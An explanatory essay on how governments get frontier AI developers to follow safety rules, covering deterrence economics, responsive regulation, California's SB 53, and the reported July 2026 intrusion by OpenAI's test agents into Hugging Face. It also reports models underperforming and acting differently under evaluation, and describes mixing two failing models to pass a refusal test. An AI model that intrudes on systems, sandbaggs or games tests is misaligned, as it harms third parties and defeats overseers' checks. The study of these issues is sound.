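# How governments get AI developers to follow safety rules, and what the bargains between them achieve

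## What does it mean for an AI developer to comply with a safety rule?

Governments in Europe, North America and Asia have begun to regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of private firms build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Policy writers call these firms frontier developers, and some laws define the term by the computing power used to train a model and by the firm's revenue. Legislators have in mind rare, large harms, such as help with a biological weapon, attacks on computer systems, or AI systems acting outside human control. The European Union, California and New York have passed binding safety rules for these firms. China requires providers to submit their public AI services to its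 internet regulator. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and its government relies mainly on agreements that companies sign voluntarily.

Compliance with an ordinary rule is often easy to check. A speed limit sets a number, and a police officer with a radar gun can measure a car's speed without understanding its engine. AI safety rules have so far had neither a number to meet nor an instrument to measure it. This leaves unclear what counts as compliance and how anyone outside the company could verify it.

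### Who holds what

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its model and what the regulator can find out. The developer has the model, the results of its own tests, and staff who can judge how much those results show. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the information that companies keep private: what data they trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal evaluations. Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this, including trade secrets and security, but withholding it can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot simply rebuild a model to check it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also keep systems in-house that are more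 capable than any they sell.

A state can compel answers under threat of penalty, buy AI services for its own departments, and decide who may sell on its territory, but it is short of people who can read the evidence. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, had 145 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. So each side has something the other wants. A company may accept safety demands because the state gives it something it values, or refrains from taking it away. Such an arrangement, written or tacit, is a state-firm bargain.

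In July 2026, AI agents (models that pursue a task on their own over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. The incident became the first large test of the new rules because California already had a reporting law in force, the EU could investigate and fine developers from 2 August, and officials in both places had to work out whether their rules covered a model still being tested.

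On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of the incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed intrusions by its own models. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Her staff had just asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

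A reporting duty can only give a government information that the company already has. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between what companies don't disclose and what researchers don't yet understand. They report that researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and that models now more often behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. A regulator with every document OpenAI has would still face both problems.

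### One aim written as three rules

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by whether the state steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its acts affect other people. The same aim, such as stopping companies from releasing a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon, leads to quite different rules at each of these stages.

A safety rule can require developers to use a specific technique. For example, it might require them to remove all texts on making and spreading dangerous pathogens from their data before training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kind of filtering kept models from picking up knowledge about biological threats, and an inspector with access to the data could check that it had been done. But the rule commits developers to one method, even as they get more and more of a model's ability from refinements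 after the initial training. A model that can search the web may also find the missing texts there.

A rule that applies to effects turns the aim into a required result: *No developer shall release a model that gives a person without expert training serious help in making a biological weapon.* The firm may achieve that result however it likes, but somebody has to measure it. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Those tests don't settle whether the releases would have broken the rule, and the only conclusive measurement would be an actual attack, which the rule exists to prevent.

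A management-based rule applies to the developer's planning. For example, *the developer shall write, publish and follow a plan that states how it will test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, what test result it would treat as too dangerous, and what it would then do.* The state doesn't prescribe the test or the threshold. A safety framework is a plan of this kind that covers several kinds of danger.

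### Why lawmakers mostly chose the plan

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a government can demand outcomes where it can measure them easily, and it can prescribe technology where firms resemble one another and their technology changes fairly slowly. The case for requiring firms to plan is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms know far more than the government about their own risks and how to control them. Frontier AI looks like an extreme example, because the tests are unreliable and the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and pass.

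In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that lawmakers start with broad principles for AI safety and leave most of the detail to developers, because safety practices were immature, regulators had limited expertise, and specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They attached conditions that lawmakers could easily leave out of a statute: regulators and third parties should closely watch how firms apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their own capacity.

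Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that these frameworks informed the binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The California and New York laws both require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and both set up channels for reporting serious safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

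Politics is also part of the reason that California and New York require plans rather than results. Earlier texts in both states required a result. A 2024 California bill would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and a year later he signed a successor that its sponsors had softened under industry pressure, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. New York's original act contained a similar ban, which a 2026 amendment removed, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The difficulty of measuring results is a good reason to prefer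 plans, but it is not obviously why these two bans disappeared.

Coglianese and Lazer describe a known weakness in rules that require firms to make plans. If a firm expects to gain less from carrying out a plan than it costs to make a proper one, it will not plan properly unless forced to. Once the plan exists, the firm learns the actual payoff, and if that is negative, it will not carry out the plan unless forced to. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases combine the two problems. A weapons test that may delay a model's launch while rivals release theirs seems to be one of these cases.

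The regulator then has to be able to judge the firm's planning, or it will get whatever plan is cheapest for the firm. It also has to check that the firm carries out the plan, since even an excellent plan may be ignored.

### Formal conformity and substantive safety

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every model, before release, for whether it can help with biological weapons. The next launch is three weeks away. The safety team had planned to have biologists work with the model for a month with its refusals switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it can do. Instead, two engineers give it a multiple-choice test over a weekend, leave the refusals on, and mark every refusal as a wrong answer. The score falls below the danger threshold, and the company publishes the result on the day and in the format the law requires.

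The company has achieved formal conformity, meaning that it has done what the rule visibly requires. Nothing in the story suggests that it also achieved substantive safety, which is a real reduction in the chance or size of harm. A dangerous model could have passed the weekend test just as easily. An official who compares the framework with the report will find a promised test, a reported test and a date. To see the weakness, she would need information held inside the company about how long the testers spent, whether the refusals were on and how the engineers scored them.

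The company said it would run a test and it ran one, so it is debatable whether it broke its promise. A real dispute has already arisen over wording of this kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company says a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its own framework. Under a management-based rule, the state judges a firm against text that the firm wrote itself, including any ambiguities in that text.

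*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) uses the term "symbolic compliance" for committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but leave practice and risk unchanged. It traces the term to older research outside AI, on how personnel departments responded to anti-discrimination law. This can happen even when nobody is cynical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise a measure once it becomes a compliance target and to lose sight of what it was supposed to measure. An honest team can also get a wrong answer, and its report may look the same as a lazy team's. Bengio and colleagues note that models can inflate their scores on multiple-choice questions by finding shortcuts, and that in experiments some models have underperformed during evaluations.

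A developer can also break a rule while making its model safer, for example by missing a filing deadline because its engineers are busy repairing a dangerous fault. An incident may also fall outside a rule altogether. A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, according to Mission Local. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report it under that law, although its agents had broken into another company.

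### Six means, and what a state must know to use them

A government that wants more than compliance on paper can use six methods. They differ considerably in how much the government must know to use them well.

| Means | What the state must know | A current instance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Which events and documents to demand, and enough to notice a missing or misleading report | California: 15 days to report a critical safety incident |
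| Inspection | What to look for, how to test a model and how to read the result | The Commission's power to evaluate a model itself |
| Permission | What counts as safe enough, before the launch | China's filing of public AI services |
| Penalty | That a breach took place, with proof that stands up in court | California's suit against OpenAI |
| Reward | What the firm values, and whether it has kept its side | The EU code of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance |
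| Exclusion | Which firm or model to shut out, and what its customers would lose | The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

An authority often starts with the method that requires the least knowledge and uses it to prepare the next. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and it may evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly began by serving an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI in November on grounds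 of unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than any AI statute. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

Exclusion differs from the other means because a government can bar a company from a market while understanding almost nothing about its models. Even a badly informed state can therefore use it, so its use is poor evidence that a model was dangerous.

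None of the six is much use where the rule does not cover the conduct. Some legal experts hold that the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still being tested. A Commission official answers, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. That is a broad reading, and the companies may contest it in court.

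## What makes a company obey a regulator?

A company that treats obeying a safety rule purely as a business decision will compare the cost of complying with what it could lose by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied this reasoning to lawbreaking in general, including tax evasion and traffic offences. He argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, lawbreakers can have ordinary motives and differ from people who obey only in what they stand to gain or lose.

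For a company facing a safety rule, a simple version of the calculation is that it complies when

C < p(F + L) + B

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that an authority finds a breach and punishes it, and F is the fine, so the expected penalty is p times F. L is anything else the company loses once the breach becomes known, such as customers, and B is any reward for visible compliance, such as easier access to public contracts.

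In a hypothetical example, a company has a turnover of $20 billion, and complying with a rule would delay its next model at a cost of $200 million. The example uses the real maximum fines, which are 3% of worldwide turnover under EU law and $1 million per violation under California's law. The largest EU fine would be $600 million, so if L and B are zero, the company complies only if p exceeds one third. California would have to find 200 separate violations and fine each at the maximum to match the cost of the delay.

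Suppose a breach of the EU rule would also lose the company $2 billion of business. The company then has $2.6 billion at stake and complies once p exceeds about 8%. Losing customers can be a stronger reason to comply than the fine, provided customers hear about the breach and care about it.

An offender who is indifferent to risk considers only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Becker pointed out that a government could then save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily, because police and courts are expensive. Present laws don't let AI regulators do this. If the European Commission had a 5% chance of catching the invented company, it would need a fine of $4 billion, or 20% of turnover, to match the cost of the delay. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction deters more than the severity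 of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks. A developer that expects to go out of business if it falls behind its rivals might behave in the same way.

### Missing documents and weak safeguards

A management-based rule makes at least two demands: the company has to publish a plan, and it has to carry the plan out properly. A regulator can notice a missing plan by looking at the company's website, but usually needs inside information to notice a weak safeguard. So the single p in the example should be two probabilities, which may be very different.

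Suppose that the company can write the documents for $2 million, while a proper safeguard still costs it $200 million in delay. The regulator has a 95% chance of noticing and punishing a missing document, and a 5% chance of noticing and punishing a weak safeguard. All of these numbers are invented. The company can expect the following costs, in millions of dollars:

| What the company does | With a $600 million fine | With the fine and a $2 billion market loss |
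|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing and keeps the weak safeguard | 570 | 2,470 |
| Publishes the documents and keeps the weak safeguard | 32 | 132 |
| Publishes the documents and builds the proper safeguard | 202 | 202 |

Formal conformity is the cheapest choice in both columns. A regulator that was better at noticing missing documents wouldn't change this, because the company already publishes them. The company would build the proper safeguard if the regulator's chance of noticing a weak one rose above one third in the first column, or about 8% in the second.

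A reward for visible compliance doesn't help either. The company gets B whether or not the safeguard its documents describe is any good, so B doesn't affect the comparison between the last two rows. The state would have to reward the safeguard itself, so it must be able to recognise a good one. If these numbers are roughly right, we would expect developers to publish on time and cut back on the parts of testing that outsiders can't see.

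### When the company can't pay, or has to race

The calculation also assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A developer that cared only about money would refuse to spend $60 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though everyone else would gain far more than that. A bigger fine wouldn't change this, because the developer still couldn't lose more than $50 billion.

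Prison terms for executives don't depend on the company's wealth. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and imprisonment as a basic question in the field. But a prison term comes after the breach. The case for rules that apply before harm occurs, such as inspection and licensing, is stronger when no company could pay for the harm.

Competition raises C. Perhaps $150 million of the $200 million cost of the delay comes from losing customers to a rival that releases its model first. If the regulator made every rival wait as well, the delay would cost the company only $50 million, and the chance of an EU fine needed to make it obey would fall from one third to about 8%. A company may therefore sincerely support a rule for everyone that it wouldn't follow alone.

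This only works if the regulator can reach the company's rivals. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that regulating domestic AI applications is broadly feasible, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. If an important competitor is beyond the regulator's reach, C stays high, and the regulator has to find more breaches or impose larger losses to get the same compliance.

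### Escalating sanctions

Becker's model gives little guidance on how an official should treat a company that might cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommended that regulators start gently and escalate only if the company doesn't respond. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement should happen, the regulator persuades. If persuasion fails, it moves up to civil penalties and then to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this approach arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

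Persuasion works as long as the regulator is able and willing to impose a severe sanction, as Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review: responsive regulation, transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) explains. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, describes the ideal regulator as a "Benign Big Gun" that can speak softly because it carries big sticks. He stresses that it also needs a range of milder sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction is enormous will rarely dare to use it, and companies know this.

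The Commission's powers resemble such a pyramid, with requests for information at the base and withdrawal from the market at the top. The theory predicts that developers will answer the early requests more fully if they believe the Commission would really withdraw a model. They have some reason to doubt it, because withdrawal would also hurt the European businesses that use the model, and it becomes harder as the model spreads.

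Tit-for-tat also needs several rounds. Forgiving a first offence makes sense for a late report or a sloppy test, because the regulator can respond to the next one, but it makes much less sense if the first serious breach could be a catastrophe. Models also change from month to month, so the company may have replaced the model that prompted an investigation by the time the regulator has moved up the pyramid.

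None of this helps a regulator that doesn't find the breach. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) discuss a government department that was less able to adjust its inspections because it used staff and resources inflexibly, and ask what theories of enforcement can offer such a regulator. Braithwaite, however, lists several studies in *Responsive regulation* as evidence that responsive regulation works, though he is one of its inventors, so his selection calls for some caution. One of the studies covers companies' compliance with disclosure rules, which is closer to publishing a safety framework than to building a good safeguard.

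### How symbols come to count as compliance

A company may have good documents and weak safeguards for reasons other than the cynical calculation of odds that the table might suggest. The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered one such explanation in her research on American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, partly to look legitimate to courts and the public. The term "symbolic compliance" comes from this research.

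Edelman went on to argue that employers had, in turn, helped to decide what the law meant in effect. As more of them adopted these structures, judges began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking how well they worked.

Because the binding rules on AI grew partly out of the developers' own safety frameworks, officials could gradually come to treat a framework, a safety committee and a long report as signs of a safe company, as Edelman's theory predicts. The regulator could then hire more people and still be unlikely to notice a weak safeguard, because the new staff would learn what a good safeguard looks like from the companies' documents.

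Lawmakers may instead have borrowed from the companies because the companies knew most about the subject. And a structure that a company creates for show can still affect how it behaves. A safety team includes people who care about safety, and they can cite a published promise when a manager wants to skip a test. Edelman's theory doesn't predict which frameworks will stay symbolic. To find out, someone has to compare what developers did before and after adopting them.

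### Who wants the rule?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A few companies can gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby hard for it. The cost is spread across the public, and most people lose too little to organise against it. Later work on regulatory capture often builds on this argument.

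Frontier AI seems vulnerable to regulatory capture. There are only a handful of companies, so they can easily coordinate their lobbying. The regulator also depends on them for information, and its technical staff may have worked for them or hope to. Capture theory predicts that the large developers will favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and that they will weaken rules that would constrain them. California softened its bill under industry pressure, which fits the second prediction.

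The first prediction fits less well, because several AI laws apply only above a threshold of computing power or revenue, so they put costs on the leaders and spare most newcomers. The theory is also hard to test because it can explain both a company's support for a rule and its opposition to one. If OpenAI asks for regulation, it may want to keep out rivals or to stop them from cutting corners. We would learn more about its motives from its lobbying on the details than from its general statements.

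Having few companies to regulate also has an advantage. An AI regulator could in principle watch every frontier developer closely, while a tax authority can audit only a small sample of taxpayers. But the regulator would then deal with the same few people year after year, and could come to serve their interests. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which gives citizen associations a role alongside the regulator and the company. A watchdog group like the one that accused OpenAI of violating California's law could play this role if it had enough information to notice more than ambiguous wording.

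### Bargaining year after year

A developer and a government will usually have to deal with each other again, so each can punish the other later. For example, the developer can withhold information about a new model, and the government can withhold a public contract. The two may therefore cooperate even where no law requires it.

A developer has more reason to obey a regulator when it expects their relationship to last. Suppose it could save $200 million once by skimping on a safeguard, but would lose the government's goodwill, worth $50 million a year, if caught. If the relationship has a 90% chance each year of lasting another year, the expected value of future goodwill is $450 million, so the developer has good reason to comply. At 70%, the value falls to about $117 million, and the developer would do better to take the $200 million. These figures are invented, ignore interest, and apply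 only if the government always notices the skimping. If it had a 5% chance of noticing, the developer's expected loss would be only $22.5 million, even in the 90% case.

So cooperation will probably weaken before an election that might change the policy, or when a developer thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead. A company that believes the race is nearly over has little reason to protect a relationship it soon won't need.

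Governments can break the bargain too. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic mainly over incidents they had reported to it, other companies would probably volunteer less information. If it never acted on such reports, companies would learn that reporting has no consequences.

A long and friendly relationship between a government and a developer doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The government may need jobs, military tools or a lead over another country from the developer, and it may accept weaker safeguards in return. Repeated bargaining explains why their bargain lasts, but whether it reduces risk depends on how much each side wants safety.

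### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

The theories so far look at one company and one regulator. But many AI products pass through at least two companies, a developer that builds a general model and a business that adapts it for a particular use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modeled this chain mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) and found that a rule on the second company alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

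In the simplest version, the upstream developer pays to bring the product to some level of safety, and the downstream company then pays to raise it further. The cost is the square of the improvement, so each additional step costs more than the one before. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

In their worked case, Laufer and colleagues set the costs and revenue to one unit each. If the two companies split the revenue evenly and no rule applies, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the downstream company adds another 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

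Now the regulator requires the downstream company to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.49. The developer responds by investing nothing, because its partner will still raise safety from zero to 0.49. Doing so leaves the partner a profit of about 0.005, which is better than giving up. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. Everyone has obeyed the rule, but the product is slightly less safe than before. With the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower the product's safety to 0.38, roughly a quarter below the level with no rule.

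A requirement on both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rule, the developer wouldn't make the larger investment, because it knows the downstream company would then earn more by cutting back. The rule lets each company count on the other's investment. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation, a more charitable explanation than Stigler's.

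The result applies to weak rules, which set the minimum at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A higher minimum can't backfire in this simple model, although one that is too high may make a company give up the product. In a revised version of the paper, the rule can still backfire if it covers both companies, but never if it covers only the upstream developer. The frontier laws in California and New York focus on upstream developers, so this problem is not a strong objection to them.

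The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. Its regulator can measure safety and strictly punishes any shortfall, which AI regulators can't yet do. Safety is a single quantity that both companies add to, although in reality a downstream company can damage the developer's safeguards. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a tool that summarises doctors' notes, where mistakes annoy the buyer, but much less plausible for protection against a biological attack. If customers pay nothing for that protection, the developer has little voluntary investment to withdraw, so a weak rule does less harm. Laufer himself cautions, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model does not measure any existing law.

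### Passing a test with two failing models

A second mathematical result, from *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), concerns tests that a company can pass without improving anything. The regulator in the paper can't look inside a model and has to judge it by its answers. Providers pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence whose value depends on their test results. The regulator wants every bad provider to expect a loss and stay out, and every good provider to expect a profit and enter.

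Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. (A set of results that has this property and includes its own boundary is called a credal set.) Many sensible-looking rules don't meet the condition.

A rule might require a model to refuse at least 75% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 75% of dangerous requests about hacking. If one model refuses 98% of the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, both fail. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, its service refuses 79% of each kind and passes. The company hasn't improved either model, and someone who keeps asking about biology will soon reach the one that is weak on biology.

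Any checklist can have this weakness, because a model fails the whole list by failing any single item, and combining models that fail on different items can mask their failures. Singh and colleagues also showed this in a simulation with three banned patterns of results. A provider that mixed all three equally got a licence when the regulator compared it with each banned pattern separately, but not when the regulator also banned mixtures of the patterns.

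Banning the mixtures could also exclude some honest providers whose results look like a mixture of bad ones. The regulator could instead set a threshold for a weighted average over all the items. This closes the loophole, but it lets a very good score in one area make up for a poor one in another, which seems unwise for catastrophic risks.

The mixed service in the refusal example arguably complies, because it refuses more than 75% of each kind of request. This is a problem only if the lawmaker used the average rate as a stand-in for something else, such as the absence of any weak model. The proof also assumes that providers know how good their models are and act on expected profit, and that the regulator sees only the answers. An inspector with access to the company's systems could notice that there are two models, so the result is partly an argument for inspection.

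### If AI does the paperwork

All these calculations treat the cost of compliance as fixed. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will reduce it. It cites an estimate that tasks related to regulation account for 1.34% of the average firm's labour costs. AI systems could take over some of AI developers' compliance work, such as attacking a new model to find its weaknesses, running standard safety tests, watching for incidents and filing transparency reports. If this lowered C, the same penalties would secure more compliance.

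The article also proposes that lawmakers write "automatability triggers" into AI laws, so that a rule takes effect only once a tool makes compliance cheap. In its example, the tool would have to determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per model. This would protect smaller companies and reduce the risk of regulating too early. However, the article acknowledges that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tool does.

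Some costs won't fall. The article's examples are guarding a data centre, tests that need human participants, and compulsory waiting periods. The last one matters because the $200 million in the example above was the cost of a delay. An AI system could cut the $2 million for documents to almost nothing and leave most of the $200 million in place. Formal conformity would then become even cheaper relative to substantive safety, and regulators would receive more and better-written reports without learning much more about the safeguards.

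The balance could shift the other way if AI made thorough testing faster, or if regulators used it to check what companies send them. The article also favours automating some of the regulator's work, and suggests lighter inspections for companies that properly use an approved compliance tool. Companies that give the tool incomplete or misleading information would not qualify, but to enforce this the regulator would need a way to find out what they had left out.

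## Does making developers publish and report their safety plans bind them?

In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect at the start of 2026. By mid-November, a watchdog had twice accused OpenAI of breaking it, and the state had sued OpenAI under much older laws.

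### What SB 53 requires

The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

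These duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

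| Duty | Who owes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Whether it exists and covers the required topics, but rarely whether staff follow it |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must include risk assessments | Whether the report exists and matches the framework |
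| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Almost nothing, because the summaries are confidential |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Almost nothing, unless the incident comes out some other way |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers, with an anonymous channel at large ones | Whether a policy exists |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

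Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Smaller ones need only give basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

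Developers must send their summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement may be one of the most valuable parts of the law, because it covers models that a company uses itself and hasn't released. But each summary is based on the developer's own assessment, so the office learns little if the assessment was poor.

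A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

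Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same design as California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. California gave no agency similar power, so developers there have more room to decide what the requirements mean.

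### A promise the developer writes itself

Suppose one developer's framework promises that biologists will spend a month trying to get dangerous help from every new model, and that the company will delay the launch if they succeed. A rival promises only appropriate evaluations and proportionate safeguards. Both then give their models only the same multiple-choice test over a weekend. The first company has broken the law and its rival probably hasn't, although neither knows whether its model is dangerous.

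Under SB 53, the developer that makes the clearest promises therefore faces the greatest legal risk. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to use the vaguer wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog that has accused OpenAI, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them [the developers] to choose what the rules are."

A large developer can face a penalty for publishing an incomplete framework, and a framework that didn't discuss thresholds at all would be incomplete. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company takes a legal risk if it makes bolder claims in interviews than in its framework. But the state can't reject a threshold for being too high or order a developer to add a test.

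A developer can also withdraw a promise it finds inconvenient. It has to publish the change and its reasons, which gives critics and customers a chance to object, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The publication requirement may still do some good, because a company that would skip a test in private may not want to announce that it has stopped doing it. How much that matters depends on whether anyone reads the new version and whether the company cares what they think.

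### How a ban became a duty to publish

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill a year earlier, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Besides banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire independent auditors every year. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If the computing power cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

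After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed the approach that SB 53 adopted, in which companies disclose their practices and the state checks their claims. An early version of SB 53 still required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Companies lobbied throughout. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the rules of similar democratic governments. It noted that it had just announced that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which it said already created requirements like many of those California was considering. It is reasonable to object to doing the same paperwork twice. The letter also suggests that SB 53 required little of OpenAI that the company hadn't already agreed to do elsewhere, which would help explain why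 the law passed.

California could lose a lot of revenue if the developers leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report put AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. A legislator who wants to strengthen SB 53 has to consider whether the state could replace this revenue.

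However, a developer that moved its head office to Texas would probably still have to obey SB 53 if it kept selling its models to Californians. To escape the law, it might have to give up one of its largest markets. The threat to leave is therefore more useful against taxes, or against a law that makes research in California more expensive, than against a duty to publish documents. The threat also didn't stop Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom voters elect separately from the governor, from suing one of the two companies that matter most to the budget.

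### The complaints against OpenAI

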